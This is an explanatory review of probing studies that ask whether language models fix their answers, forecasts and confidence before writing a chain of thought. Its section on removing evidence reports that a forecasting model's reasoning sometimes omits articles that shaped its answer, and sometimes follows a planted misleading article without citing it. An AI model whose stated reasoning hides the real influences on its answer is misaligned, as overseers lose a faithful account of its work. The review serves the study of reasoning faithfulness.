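Forecasts differ from yes-or-no answers and tool calls because the prompt may not contain enough information to establish the correct answer. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) studies models that answer questions about future events, such as which court will hold the first hearing of a rapper charged with a terror offence. Most prompts include a few news articles. The model reasons, gives a short answer and states the probability that the answer is correct. The authors come from Goodfire and Eternis, a company that trains forecasting models. Silico, Goodfire's automated research platform, ran the experiments with human feedback, and the authors reviewed and edited the designs, code and findings.

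Most of the probe experiments use Eternis-Forecaster 8B, which Eternis made from Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning. The probe predicts whether the model's answer will turn out to be correct, so it reads an estimate of reliability rather than an early answer. It also pools the hidden states of many tokens, whereas the probes described so far read the hidden state of a single token.

The probe's AUC was already about 0.76 when the pooled text ended with the prompt. At that point, all the model's replies to a question share the same hidden states, so the probe can separate easy questions from hard ones but cannot tell a good reply from a bad one to the same question. Questions were easier when the articles in the prompt mentioned the correct answer. The model got 86–94% of these right, compared with 26–33% of the others. But this cannot explain the whole score. If a tenth of the prompts contained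 the answer, a probe that detected only this would reach an AUC of about 0.62.

The pooled probes improved as the reasoning went on. Sarfati and colleagues argue that pooling recovers information that no single position retains. This fits the suggestion that the drop in the tool-call experiments came from reading one token at a time, although the probes in the two studies predict different things.

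### Calibration against the stated probability

A forecaster is well calibrated if the events it calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. To measure this, Sarfati and colleagues sort $N$ forecasts into bins by confidence and compute the expected calibration error (ECE):

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(b) - \text{conf}(b)\bigr|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of forecasts in bin $b$, $\text{conf}(b)$ is their average confidence, and $\text{acc}(b)$ is the share that were correct. An ECE of 0.09 means confidence and accuracy differ by 9 percentage points on average.

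The 8B forecaster was overconfident. Answers to which it gave a probability of about 0.93 were correct 70% of the time, and those at 0.75 only 44%. The probes did better, including on two general-purpose GLM models that had no training as forecasters in this study:

| Model | AUC, probe | AUC, stated | ECE, probe | ECE, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | 0.756 | 0.758 | 0.044 | 0.093 |
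| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.768 | 0.669 | 0.054 | 0.287 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.783 | 0.691 | 0.102 | 0.255 |

These probes also read the reasoning, so the table does not measure what the model's activations contain before it starts reasoning. For the 8B forecaster, the probe and the stated probability rank right answers above wrong ones equally well. The probe's only advantage is better calibration, which is expected because it was trained on thousands of forecasts with known outcomes. Adjusting the stated probabilities with the same data might remove much of the difference. In a test on mathematics problems with a model trained for calibration, adjusted stated confidence had a lower ECE (0.125) than the probe (0.143).

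### How much of a forecast precedes the reasoning

Sarfati and colleagues forced the larger Eternis-Forecaster 32B to answer without reasoning by giving it an empty thinking section followed by the opening of an answer. They compared this forced answer with the answer the model gave most often when it reasoned freely. The two matched on 67% of the questions in the main test set, and on 64% and 56% in two sets of questions drawn from Al Jazeera. The probabilities the model stated with and without reasoning were also similar, with a rank correlation of 0.90 on the main set.

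Sarfati and colleagues conclude that the forecast is largely fixed before the reasoning begins. At a match rate of 56–67%, a third or more of the answers differ, but some of those differences may be due to chance. When the 8B model reasoned freely, its most common answer to a question accounted for only 30–66% of its replies, depending on how randomly the software picked tokens. The match rate would be easier to interpret if compared with how often two separate batches of reasoned answers from the 32B model agree.

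Reasoning raised accuracy by only 1.9 points on the main set. Of the questions the model got wrong when forced to answer before reasoning, it corrected 4% after reasoning and gave the same wrong answer on 72%. More often, reasoning increased the probability of the answer that was already most probable.

Reasoning may add little to forecasts. In an ordering puzzle, the prompt determines the answer, and each written step brings the model closer to it. But if none of the articles indicates which court will hold a hearing, more steps cannot supply that fact, and the model can only rely on what it learned in training. A forecast that stays the same after reasoning is therefore weak evidence about whether the same model would keep its early answer to a problem it could work out.

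### Removing evidence

If the forecast comes straight from the prompt, the written reasoning may leave out some of the evidence that shaped it. Sarfati and colleagues tested this on the 8B model by removing one article at a time from 354 questions, which gave 1,303 comparisons. They averaged the stated probability over three replies with the article and three without it. They measured how much the reasoning changed by comparing the wording of the two sets of replies, allowing for variation between replies to the same prompt.

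The stated probability moved by more than 0.05 in 460 comparisons. In 107 of these, or 23%, the reasoning changed no more than it would have by chance. Across all comparisons, the change in probability and the change in wording had a rank correlation of only 0.215.

Some of those 460 shifts may be due to chance. If the stated probability varies from reply to reply with a standard deviation of 0.07, the difference between two averages of three replies has a standard deviation of about 0.057. More than a third of comparisons would then pass the 0.05 threshold even if the articles had no effect, and about that share did pass. Removing an article that had no influence should leave the reasoning unchanged, so the 23% may overstate how often the reasoning omits a real influence.

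The results differed when the researchers added evidence. After they inserted a fabricated, misleading article, the model followed the article and cited it on 81.2% of 489 questions, and followed it without mentioning it on another 2.5%.

### Deciding which questions need reasoning

Forcing an answer also takes little compute, so Sarfati and colleagues used the forced answer to decide when the 32B model should reason before answering. For each question, they took the eight most probable forced answers, rescaled their probabilities $p_i$ to add up to 1, and computed the entropy $H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$. The entropy is 0 when one answer has all the probability and about 2.1 when all eight are equally likely.

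Sarfati and colleagues then split the test questions into thirds by entropy. Accuracy went from 54% without reasoning to 56% with it in the lowest third, from 35% to 39% in the middle third, and from 9% to 13% in the highest. The gain was four points in both the middle and highest thirds, although they describe reasoning as useful mainly in the middle one.

A small classifier used the entropy and similar signals to choose between answering at once and reasoning first. It saved 30–47% of the generated tokens and kept accuracy within about one point of always reasoning. This is only modest evidence for the classifier, because reasoning raised accuracy by just 1.9 points overall, so skipping it on a random 40% of questions would lower accuracy by only about 0.8 points. The classifier did beat random selection, but a task on which reasoning matters more would be a harder test. Sarfati and colleagues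 also propose fetching more articles for the high-entropy questions, but they have not tried this.

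## Tasks whose answers cannot be read in advance

Forecasts and tool calls depend mostly on matching a request against information in the prompt. Probes do much worse on questions that require the model to calculate one result and then use it in the next calculation. Arithmetic is useful for studying why, because researchers know every intermediate value and can look for each one in the model's activations.

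### Arithmetic problems with known intermediate values

In *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026) gave models short chains of equations and asked for the value of one variable. Their earlier version, *Think-to-Talk or Talk-to-Think?* (2024), gives the example A=2+3, B=A+3. The letters, digits and signs vary at random, and every value is a single digit. The prompt includes three worked examples that show how to write out the steps. Most of the nine models solve nearly every problem.

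For each token, layer and variable, the 2026 version trains a linear probe to name the variable's correct value from the hidden state. A value counts as decodable from the first token at which the best layer's probe exceeds 90% accuracy. If B is the variable asked for, the results for Qwen2.5-7B look like this:

| Position | Text | Values decodable so far |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | A=2+3 | none |
| −2 | B=A+3 | none |
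| −1 | B=? | none |
| 0 (reasoning starts) | B=A+3 | none |
| 1 | A=2+3 | none |
| 2 | A=5 | A |
| 3 | B=A+3 | A |
| 4 | B=5+3 | A |
| 5 | B=8 | A and B |

The model reads "2+3" in the prompt and writes it again at position 1, but the probe reaches the threshold for A only in the equation that gives the result. When the equations are in the opposite order, the probe reaches the threshold for the intermediate result at the token immediately before the model writes it. It could hardly do so later, because the model predicts the digit from the hidden state at that token.

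Before the reasoning, the best probe at any token and layer predicted A correctly 49% of the time and B about 21% of the time, which is close to guessing for B. On four of the nine models, the probe for B scored exactly 17.8%, which suggests that it always predicted the most common digit.

How well a probe can read a value from the prompt depends largely on how many calculations the value takes. The probes perfectly read values that the prompt states, such as B=2. On problems that put the equations in the opposite order, they read values that take one calculation with 29–67% accuracy, depending on the model, and values that take two with 18–26%. Some problems also include an equation that the answer does not depend on. Qwen2.5-7B's probe read the value in this equation from the prompt almost as well as a needed value (44% and 48%), but only the needed value became decodable during the reasoning.

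The 2024 version reported that probes could read one-step values almost perfectly before the reasoning began. A change in the probe's training may explain why the 2026 result differs. In the 2026 version, no arithmetic expression appears in both the training and the test problems, so a probe trained on 2+3 is never tested on it. Only 110 sums and differences of single digits have a single-digit result, so without this separation, a probe could learn from thousands of examples that the symbols 2, + and 3 go with 5, even if the model had not added them.

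The remaining 49% may partly reflect computation by the probe rather than the model. If a hidden state represents two numbers by how far it extends along two directions, a linear classifier can add them. On the other hand, a linear probe would miss a value that the model stores in a more complicated form.

### The format of the worked examples

What a probe can read also depends on the steps shown in the worked examples. Kudo and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B the same kind of two-step problem with three different formats:

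| Format of the examples | Accuracy of the model | One-step value readable in the prompt | Two-step answer readable in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| All steps | 100% | 51% | 18% |
| Intermediate results only | 99.5% | 70% | 35% |
| Final answer only | 77.8% | 69% | 41% |

When the examples gave only the final answer, the model solved 77.8% of the problems, and the two-step answer was more than twice as readable in the prompt as when the examples showed every step. The model can therefore often do both calculations without writing them out, but it does less of the work in advance when the examples include the steps. So a probe's failure under the usual prompt does not prove that the model cannot do the calculation in a single pass.

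### Which hidden states the written answer depends on

Kudo and colleagues used activation patching to find which hidden states influence the answer. They saved the model's hidden states from one problem and inserted some of them while the model worked on another. Suppose the first problem is A=1+B, B=2+4, with the answer 7, and the second is A=2+B, B=1+3, with the answer 6. The researchers keep the second problem's reasoning text fixed and replace its hidden states over one equation, in four neighbouring layers, with those from the first. If the model now answers 7, the replaced states affect the answer.

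In Qwen2.5-7B, replacing states in the reasoning often changed the final answer, while replacing states in the prompt had little effect. The most recent relevant equation mattered most. In a problem with B=2+3 and A=1+B, the 5 in "B=5" depended on the "2+3" that the model had just written and hardly on the same expression in the prompt. The 5 in "A=1+5" then depended on the written "B=5" and not on the earlier "2+3", so the model seems to have copied the result instead of recalculating it. In other model families, the prompt had a weak influence.

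Kudo and colleagues conclude from this that the chain of thought is faithful to the final answer. The evidence is good for these problems, since later steps do use values from earlier written steps. But the test is biased toward the written text, because when the researchers patch the prompt, the reasoning still contains the original problem's results, which compete with the altered states. The model might rely more on the prompt if those results were missing. Kudo and colleagues also do not address whether the state before the reasoning influences which steps the model writes.

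They point out that Cox and colleagues' sports questions need only factual or common-sense knowledge, while the deduction puzzles and the arithmetic require working something out. This explains how Cox and colleagues could read most answers early while the other group could read almost none.

### How close to the end an exact answer appears

The arithmetic problems are short and follow a fixed pattern. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, tested 12 more varied tasks, including common-sense questions, school mathematics and logic puzzles. Three of them require many explicit steps:

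- Parity: decide whether a digit occurs an even or odd number of times in a sequence, such as the number of 2s among 41 digits.
- Cycle: decide whether a path connects two points in a list of one-way links, which form either one large loop or two smaller loops of equal size.
- Subsum: find the last digit of the largest sum that can be made from a list of numbers without using two neighbours.

Their probe, the Tele-Lens, is more flexible than a linear one. It transforms a hidden state $\mathbf{h}$ with two small trained matrices, $A$ and $B$, and then applies the model's own unembedding matrix $L$:

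$$\mathbf{p} = \text{softmax}\bigl(\text{GeLU}(\mathbf{h}A)\,B\,L\bigr)$$

Here $\mathbf{p}$ gives a probability for each token. Training changes $A$ and $B$ but leaves $L$ fixed. Because GeLU is nonlinear, the probe can detect information that a linear probe would miss, so its failure is stronger evidence that the answer is absent.

Xu and colleagues used Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, unmodified. They also trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the 12 tasks by reinforcement learning, which made its reasoning shorter and more regular. They treat the trained model's ability to plan as an upper bound. Their earliest readouts come from the first few tokens of the reasoning, slightly after the pre-reasoning position.

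At those tokens, the probe was near chance on Parity, Cycle and Subsum. On Parity, the researchers also applied it after the model had counted each of the last few digits. With one digit left to count, the probe gave the right answer a probability of 0.51 for both models, which is about chance, even though the model's text already contained the count so far and the prompt contained the remaining digit. After the model counted the last digit, the probability rose to 0.97 for the trained model and 0.94 for Qwen3-32B.

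The jump is so sudden partly because of the task. Each occurrence of the digit changes the answer from even to odd or back, so a model that has counted 40 of 41 digits may be no more able to guess the answer than one that has counted none. Cycle is similar because examining the links locally doesn't reveal the answer. Every point has one link in and one link out, whether there are two loops or one. In one of the paper's examples, it only becomes clear that the answer is no after eight links, when the path returns to its starting point without reaching the target. A probe's score on these tasks can stay at chance while the model makes steady progress. On a task where each step rules out some of the options, we expect the score to rise gradually.

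The early signal was much stronger on common-sense questions. Xu and colleagues call it a "gist", because on almost all tasks it was less accurate than the model's direct answers without reasoning. They take this as evidence that the signal comes from pattern matching rather than a reasoning plan. However, the comparison somewhat favors direct answers, because they benefit from further processing after the model switches to answering, while the Tele-Lens had to learn to read the answer from at most 4,000 training problems per task.

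Still, the signal distinguishes easy questions from hard ones. Xu and colleagues had Qwen3-32B skip its reasoning whenever the Tele-Lens made a confident prediction within the first five tokens. The model skipped reasoning on 16.2% of the common-sense questions and on none of the Parity problems. Average accuracy fell by 0.03 points, but the model skipped reasoning on only 2.8% of questions across all tasks.

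### Shortcuts that look like planning

Xu and colleagues also tried to predict the total length of the reasoning from its first hidden states, since the length should be readable in advance if the model had planned its steps. On Parity and Subsum, the predictions correlated strongly with the actual lengths.

A probe can predict the length of the reasoning from the length of the input even if the model has no plan, because a model that goes through a sequence one item at a time writes about twice as much for a sequence twice as long. Cycle helps distinguish planning from this effect, because the length of its reasoning depends on how far the model must follow the links, not on how many links the prompt lists. The predictions were poor on Cycle and unreliable on the common-sense questions.

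A similar caution applies to predicting the words of the reasoning. For the trained model, the probe's five best guesses included the correct token more than half the time for each of the next two tokens. The probe could predict further ahead mainly on tasks such as Parity and Cycle, where the reasoning follows a template. Predicting that the next line will name another digit and update the count does not require information about the final count.

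### Problems answered without written steps

The experiments so far examine models that go on to write their reasoning. In *Do LLMs Really Think Step-by-step In Implicit Reasoning?*, Yu (2024) tested what a model can do without writing any, by asking it to answer arithmetic chains immediately. One chain is E=8, D=E−5, C=D+2, B=C+5, A=B−1, which gives the values 8, 3, 5, 10 and 9. The prompt ends with "A=", so the next token has to be the answer. Yu trained a linear probe for each value at each layer, using the hidden states of the last prompt token.

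One model was Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which was told to answer directly. The other was a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model that other researchers had trained to solve problems without writing the steps, by gradually removing the steps from its training examples. The table gives both models' accuracy with the equations in the original order and in reverse. All values lie between 0 and 19, so guessing would score about 5%.

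| Number of equations | Qwen, original | Qwen, reversed | Mistral, original | Mistral, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 99.8% | 89.0% | 78.2% | 13.7% |
| 4 | 83.2% | 41.9% | 31.9% | 4.7% |
| 5 | 65.2% | 14.9% | 4.8% | 1.8% |

In Mistral, each value became readable in later layers than the one before. The second value started to become readable at about layer 20 of 32 with three equations, and at layer 23 with four. With five, the model ran out of layers before reaching the last two values, so the limit on consecutive steps in a single pass can be observed directly in a trained model.

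In Qwen, the probes found the first and last values but hardly any of the intermediate ones, especially in longer chains. Yu suggests that the model guesses the answer from experience without working through the steps. But these probes read only the last token. In the original order, the model could compute D where it reads D=E−5 and use the result at later positions without copying D to the last token.

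The reversed problems support this alternative. When E=8 comes last, the model cannot calculate any value until it reaches the end of the list, so it has to work through the whole chain in the last few tokens. Qwen's accuracy on five equations then drops from 65.2% to 14.9%. A model that guessed from a general impression of the numbers should be less sensitive to their order. Probing the earlier tokens in Qwen2.5-72B would test this properly.

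Training a model from scratch gives more control over what it has memorised. In *The Kinetics of Reasoning*, Pengmei, Mavromatis and colleagues (2025) trained 12-layer transformers on invented facts, some with reasoning traces and some without. One task, Composition, requires linking facts, as in finding the country where Alice's employer has its headquarters. The models learned every individual fact, but their training questions combined facts about only 90% of the entities, and the test questions used the other 10%.

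| Task (smallest version) | Accuracy on new entities, without traces | Accuracy on new entities, with traces |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison: which of three has the highest value? | 91% | 96% |
| Sorting: put three in order | 18% | 92% |
| Composition: follow two links | 0% | 100% |
| Intersection: find the one entity that meets two conditions | 0% | 1% |

All the models scored 100%, with or without traces, on the entities whose facts they had learned to combine. A model can therefore answer a two-step question in a single pass if training has made the combination familiar. The number of steps does not by itself determine whether a model can answer in one pass.

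The models without traces failed completely on new Composition questions. One likely reason is that they have to look up both facts in a single pass, the second in higher layers than the first, and training never required the new entities' facts to be available in those higher layers. A model that writes down the first result can start looking up the second fact from the bottom layer in its next pass.

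Pengmei and colleagues also applied probes to the Comparison models. When there was no trace, the answer was unreadable in the early layers and became clearer towards the output. It was readable at every layer once a trace had been written, as we would expect when the text contains the values to compare.

Intersection differs in that the models usually fail even with traces. They listed the candidates for each condition correctly 93% of the time but almost never identified the one entity in both lists. So a task can be too hard for a single pass and get no easier when the model writes out its reasoning. A lack of benefit from reasoning therefore doesn't show that the model could already do the task beforehand.

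### Does the benefit of reasoning predict what is readable?

Cox and colleagues observed that answers tend to be less readable in advance on tasks where reasoning helps more, but there are clear exceptions. Gemma 2 2B gains nothing from reasoning on the deduction task, yet its AUC is only 0.688. Gemma 2 9B gains 11 points on the sports questions and still has an AUC of 0.956.

The benefit of reasoning is a model's accuracy with reasoning minus its accuracy without it. This difference can be small because both accuracies are high, as on Social Chemistry, or because both are low, as with Gemma 2 2B on deduction and the small transformers on Intersection. We expect an early answer only when both are high.

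The accuracy of direct answers avoids this problem. Across the 20 combinations of model and task, its rank correlation with the AUC is about 0.71, compared with about −0.34 for the benefit of reasoning. These figures are rough because there are only four tasks, but the difference between them is large.

We can also estimate what AUC to expect from direct accuracy. Suppose that a model works out some yes-or-no answers in a single pass and guesses the rest. If its direct accuracy is $a$, the share it guesses is $u = 2(1-a)$, because half of the guesses are right. Now suppose that the state before the reasoning fully reveals the final answer to the questions the model has worked out and contains nothing about the others. The probe can then rank every yes-no pair correctly except those in which both answers were still open, where it has an even chance:

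$$\text{AUC} = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}u^2 = 1 - 2(1-a)^2$$

This assumes that "yes" and "no" are equally common and equally likely to be open. For the two tasks with the most varied results, it gives:

| Model | Deduction, expected | Deduction, measured | Sports, expected | Sports, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
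| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.85 | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.96 |

Gemma 2 2B's low score on deduction is about what we would expect from a model that can work out only a quarter of the answers. Gemma 2 9B's high score on sports is also less surprising, because the model gets 77.8% right without reasoning. Reasoning adds 11 points, so most of its answers could be readable in advance.

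On sports, the measured AUC is higher than estimated for all five models. The estimate assumes that a model is undecided whenever it has not worked out the answer, but it may already lean towards a wrong answer that it later gives. A probe trained to predict the model's answers can detect this leaning, which raises its AUC.

On deduction, the two larger Qwen models fall well below the estimate. They may work out less of the answer in advance when the prompt shows written reasoning, as Qwen2.5-7B did in the arithmetic experiments. The probe may also be missing the answer, because a difference of averages finds only what all the "yes" states have in common. The activations for a judgement about the order of three books may differ from those for one about three birds.

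Another result from Cox and colleagues suggests that the probe misses something. When they replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis, no model changed more than 20% of its correct answers on deduction. The models apparently did not need the written reasoning for most of those answers, even though the probe had trouble reading them at the colon. Some of the unchanged answers will have been lucky guesses, and each figure comes from only 50 replies.

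Unlike the larger Qwen models, Gemma 2 9B scores well above the estimate on deduction. Under the earlier bell-curve assumption, its AUC of 0.878 corresponds to predicting about 80% of its final answers, but only 65.4% of its direct answers were right. The direct-answer prompt may understate what this model computes when given the usual prompt.

A better rule would therefore start from how much of the answer the model computes while reading the actual prompt. A direct-answer test measures this only roughly, because a different prompt can lead the model to do different work. The rule would also have to account for early leanings toward a wrong answer, which can make the final answer readable even when it is incorrect. Finally, it would have to consider whether partial progress on the task helps predict the answer, which it does not on Parity.

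Researchers also need to measure how much the final answer depends on chance during the reasoning. They could sample several replies to each prompt and count how often the final answers agree. If the answers often disagree, even a perfect probe would have a low AUC. If they nearly always agree and the probe still fails, either the model works out the answer only by writing the steps, or its activations already encode the answer in a form the probe cannot read.

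## What a successful probe may be reading instead of a decision

If a probe at the pre-reasoning position predicts the final answer, the hidden state contains something that correlates with that answer. It may be a decision, but the probe could also score well by detecting a cue in the question, calculating the answer itself, reading information about the correct answer rather than the model's own answer, or detecting a word the model is about to write.

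### Cues in the question

Suppose most anachronism questions whose answer is "yes" mention a modern device. A probe that detected modern devices would score well even if the model had never compared the device with the date. Researchers can check for this by training a classifier on the question text alone and comparing its accuracy with the probe's.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compares probes with text-based classifiers on three targets. Its probe was 98.2% accurate at telling whether a question concerned the period after the model's training cutoff, but text features alone reached 94–95%, because the year in the question nearly determines the label. For predicting whether the model would answer correctly, the hidden states added at most about three points. For predicting whether it would refuse or make something up, they beat a classifier based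 on word frequencies by 7.4 points.

For a fair comparison, the text classifier has to be about as simple as the probe. A classifier based on word frequencies cannot capture the clash between "iPhone" and "Iwo Jima", so a probe that beats it proves little. A large language model would solve the question itself, so if it matched the probe, that would not prove that the probe relies on a cue.

Another approach is to balance the cues across the questions. If every player and phrase in the sports questions appeared equally often with "yes" and "no", neither could reveal the answer on its own. *Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) used matched pairs in a related problem, decoding a path that a model could have chosen but did not from the model's activations. In an earlier version, a probe could find the target by elimination once it had identified the chosen path. Sion therefore built pairs of environments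 in which the choice and the vectors for the candidate paths were identical but the target switched. A probe that reads only those vectors must give the same answer for both members of a pair, so it can be right at most half the time. With this control, decoding from the model's activations was 52.1% accurate, consistent with chance.

### What the probe can work out by itself

A powerful probe may learn the task itself instead of reading the answer from the model. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a test for this, using probes that label each word in a sentence as a noun, a verb or one of 43 other types. For their control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label and trained the same probe to predict it. The language model cannot represent these arbitrary labels, so a probe can succeed only by memorising which word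 has which label. They define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes are equally accurate on the real labels, but the neural network can learn almost any labelling, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about the language model.

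Control tasks need something that appears in both the training and the test data, as words do. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts them to states taken from different points in a chain of thought. Its probes predict whether patching in a given state lets the model recover the answer. Patching succeeds more often with earlier states, so a probe could score well just by detecting a state's position in the chain. One control shuffles the labels among states from the same position, which preserves each position's success rate but removes any link between a label and its individual state. The real probe has to score higher than a probe trained on the shuffled labels.

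The pre-reasoning states all come from the same position, and no question appears twice, so a probe trained on shuffled answers would score at chance on new questions however powerful it was. This control therefore could not detect a probe that had learned to calculate the answer itself. A better test would train the same kind of probe on the model's earliest layers, where little has been computed, or on a quantity the model does not need to compute. In the arithmetic experiments, for example, Kudo and colleagues' probe read an irrelevant value from the prompt almost as well as a needed one.

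This objection is weak against Cox and colleagues' difference-of-averages probe, which can compute very little on its own. It is stronger against the logistic regressions in the tool-call experiments, and strongest against nonlinear probes.

### The correct answer or the model's answer

Cox and colleagues' scores on anachronisms are too high for a probe that reads only the correct answer. A more direct test uses only the questions the model gets wrong. Han and colleagues did this with Qwen3-8B on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions. On the 102 questions the model answered incorrectly, their probe gave the model's letter 79.8% of the time and the correct letter 11.5%. These readings come from positions throughout the reasoning, so they do not establish what a probe reads before the reasoning starts.

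### The argument from determinism

Suppose the software always picks the most probable token. The prompt $x$ then fixes the reasoning $r = R(x)$. Suppose also that the model takes its answer entirely from the reasoning, so that $a = A(r)$. Substituting one into the other gives

$$a = A(R(x))$$

The prompt $x$ alone determines the answer, even though the model works out the answer entirely in its reasoning $R(x)$. Someone who knew the prompt and could calculate $A(R(x))$ would predict the answer every time.

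Even when runs are sampled randomly, agreement between them does not show that the model had decided on its answer in advance. A model that counts the 2s in a sequence correctly will reach the same answer on every run, whatever words it uses along the way.

A prompt can determine the answer even when a simple probe can't read that answer from the activations, so the argument does not make every successful probe trivial. In Han and colleagues' synthetic task, DecisionDepth, the model follows a short chain of rules to pick one of several candidates, all of which the prompt presents in the same way. Qwen3.5-4B chose correctly in 98.7% of 1,040 replies, so the question almost completely determined its answer. Yet a probe at the end of the prompt identified that answer only 17.8% of the time, compared with 18.0% by chance.

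When a simple probe succeeds, it has found either information that the model's layers have made easy to read or a cue that was easy to read from the start. In both cases, the reasoning may still contribute to the answer. Sion, too, thinks the useful question is how the model organises and uses the information in its input.

### Several runs of one question

A model answers some questions differently on different runs. Comparing runs of the same question is a stricter test of whether a probe reads a decision, because the cues, the difficulty and the correct answer are the same in each. Any difference between a "yes" run and a "no" run must have arisen during the run.

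Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, expresses this by splitting the AUC into two parts. A probe's score on a mixed set of runs is

$$\text{AUC}_{\text{pooled}} = \lambda\,\text{AUC}_{\text{within}} + (1-\lambda)\,\text{AUC}_{\text{between}}$$

where $\lambda$ is the share of compared pairs in which both runs answer the same question. If a predictor uses only the question, every within-question pair is a tie and $\text{AUC}_{\text{within}}$ is exactly 0.5. If there is only one run per question, $\lambda$ is 0, and the score contains no within-question comparisons at all.

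At the pre-reasoning position, all runs of a question share the same hidden state, so no probe there can score above 0.5 at telling those runs apart. Repeated runs can still measure how uncertain the answer is at that point. If the model answers "yes" in 70% of runs, the most a probe can read from the state is that 70%. In *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025) studied whether reasoning models represent the alternative paths their replies could take, and report that hidden activations can predict the distribution of future outcomes. That distribution is a better target for a probe than one sampled answer, because a model that leans 70% towards "yes" has not yet settled on an answer.

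Even without repeated runs, a high AUC limits how much can be left to chance. Say that each question has a usual answer, that half of the usual answers are "yes", and that every run has a probability $\varepsilon$ of ending in the other one. A probe that reads the usual answer perfectly ranks a "yes" run above a "no" run with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^2$ and ties with probability $2\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)$. Its AUC is

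$$(1-\varepsilon)^2 + \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon) = 1-\varepsilon$$

Cox and colleagues sampled the model's replies and still measured a score of 0.999 for Gemma 2 9B on anachronisms. If chance affects all questions equally, only about one run in a thousand can end in the unusual answer. The determinism argument applies to these questions because their answers hardly vary. There are almost no differing runs to compare, so researchers would have to intervene on the model to find out whether its reasoning matters. The same model's score of 0.956 on the sports questions allows more variation. Up to 4.4% of runs could end in the unusual answer if chance affects all questions equally. If chance is concentrated in some questions, up to about 30% of questions could be equally likely to get either answer.

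### What the repeated-run studies found

Bulut found that a probe for predicting whether a solution would be correct had mostly learned which problems were hard. The study used 128 mathematics problems with 256 solutions each, written by R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model. The probe's input was the hidden states of a solution's first four tokens. Across problems, its AUC was 0.849, close to an earlier published result. Among solutions to the same problem, its AUC was 0.496, indistinguishable from chance, and it stayed near chance at all ten points tested up to the 512th token. This within-problem test covered the 22 problems that had enough right and wrong solutions.

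Difficulty alone can produce scores this high. Bulut predicted whether each of 192,315 solutions by DeepSeek-R1 succeeded from the other attempts at the same problem, without reading the solution or the problem. The AUC was 0.873, even though most problems had only one other attempt.

A probe trained to separate attempts at the same problem did slightly better, reaching 0.556 after 32 tokens. Most of the signal came from three problems on which failures were rare. On two of these problems, the failed solutions were four to six times shorter than the successful ones, which suggests that the model sometimes started answering without working out the problem. A probe could detect that from the first few tokens.

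*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports a more positive result for models that pass each token through the same layers several times. Across questions, features of the question predicted correctness about as well as hidden states did, but the hidden states helped separate two answers to the same question. In another test, on replies that had not stated an answer within 48 tokens, the hidden states reached an AUC of 0.758, while a word-frequency classifier reached 0.641. An early state can therefore carry information about how a particular run will end, though the evidence so far is mixed.

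Both studies predict whether the model will be correct, not which answer it will give. For a given yes-or-no question, one determines the other. But a mathematics problem has many possible incorrect answers, and a state might distinguish between them even if it carries no information about whether the model will be right. Repeating the sports questions many times and probing the first few reasoning tokens would test for an early answer more directly. The choice of position could matter a great deal. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues, in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, hypothesise that outcomes depend heavily on a few "forking tokens", where sampling a different token leads to a very different result. A probe may find little before such a token.

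### The word about to be written

Hidden states also contain information about upcoming words. *Future Lens* (2023) used a single hidden state of GPT-J-6B, an older language model, to predict tokens at least two places ahead, and at some layers it was right more than 48% of the time. When a model discusses several options, a probe may therefore detect the option the model is about to name, and researchers may mistake this for the model's answer.

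Han and colleagues separated the two by training the same kind of probe for two targets at the same position. They looked for places where the model was about to name a wrong candidate and had not yet named the right one. One probe had to predict the candidate named next, $M$, and the other the final answer, $F$. They used only replies that ended correctly. Each probe scores candidate $k$ by

$$s_k = (U\mathbf{x})^{\top}(V\mathbf{a}_k)$$

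where $\mathbf{x}$ is the hidden state, $\mathbf{a}_k$ is a vector for the candidate, and the trained matrices $U$ and $V$ reduce each of them to four numbers. The probe picks the candidate with the highest score.

With $K$ candidates, guessing the final answer succeeds $1/K$ of the time. The next mention is always a wrong candidate, so a probe that had learned only to avoid the right one would succeed $1/(K-1)$ of the time. The emission gap subtracts these chance levels, averaged over the questions:

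$$\Delta = \left[\text{Acc}(M) - \tfrac{1}{K-1}\right] - \left[\text{Acc}(F) - \tfrac{1}{K}\right]$$

| Model and task | Next mention (chance) | Final answer (chance) | Emission gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, DecisionDepth | 96.6% (23.4%) | 22.1% (18.6%) | 0.696 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, DecisionDepth | 86.7% (24.4%) | 24.0% (19.2%) | 0.575 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, Logical Deduction | 70.5% (21.1%) | 16.6% (17.3%) | 0.511 |

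The last row is weaker evidence. Only 61 positions on Logical Deduction came before the first mention of the right answer, so Han and colleagues used a larger set that includes later positions.

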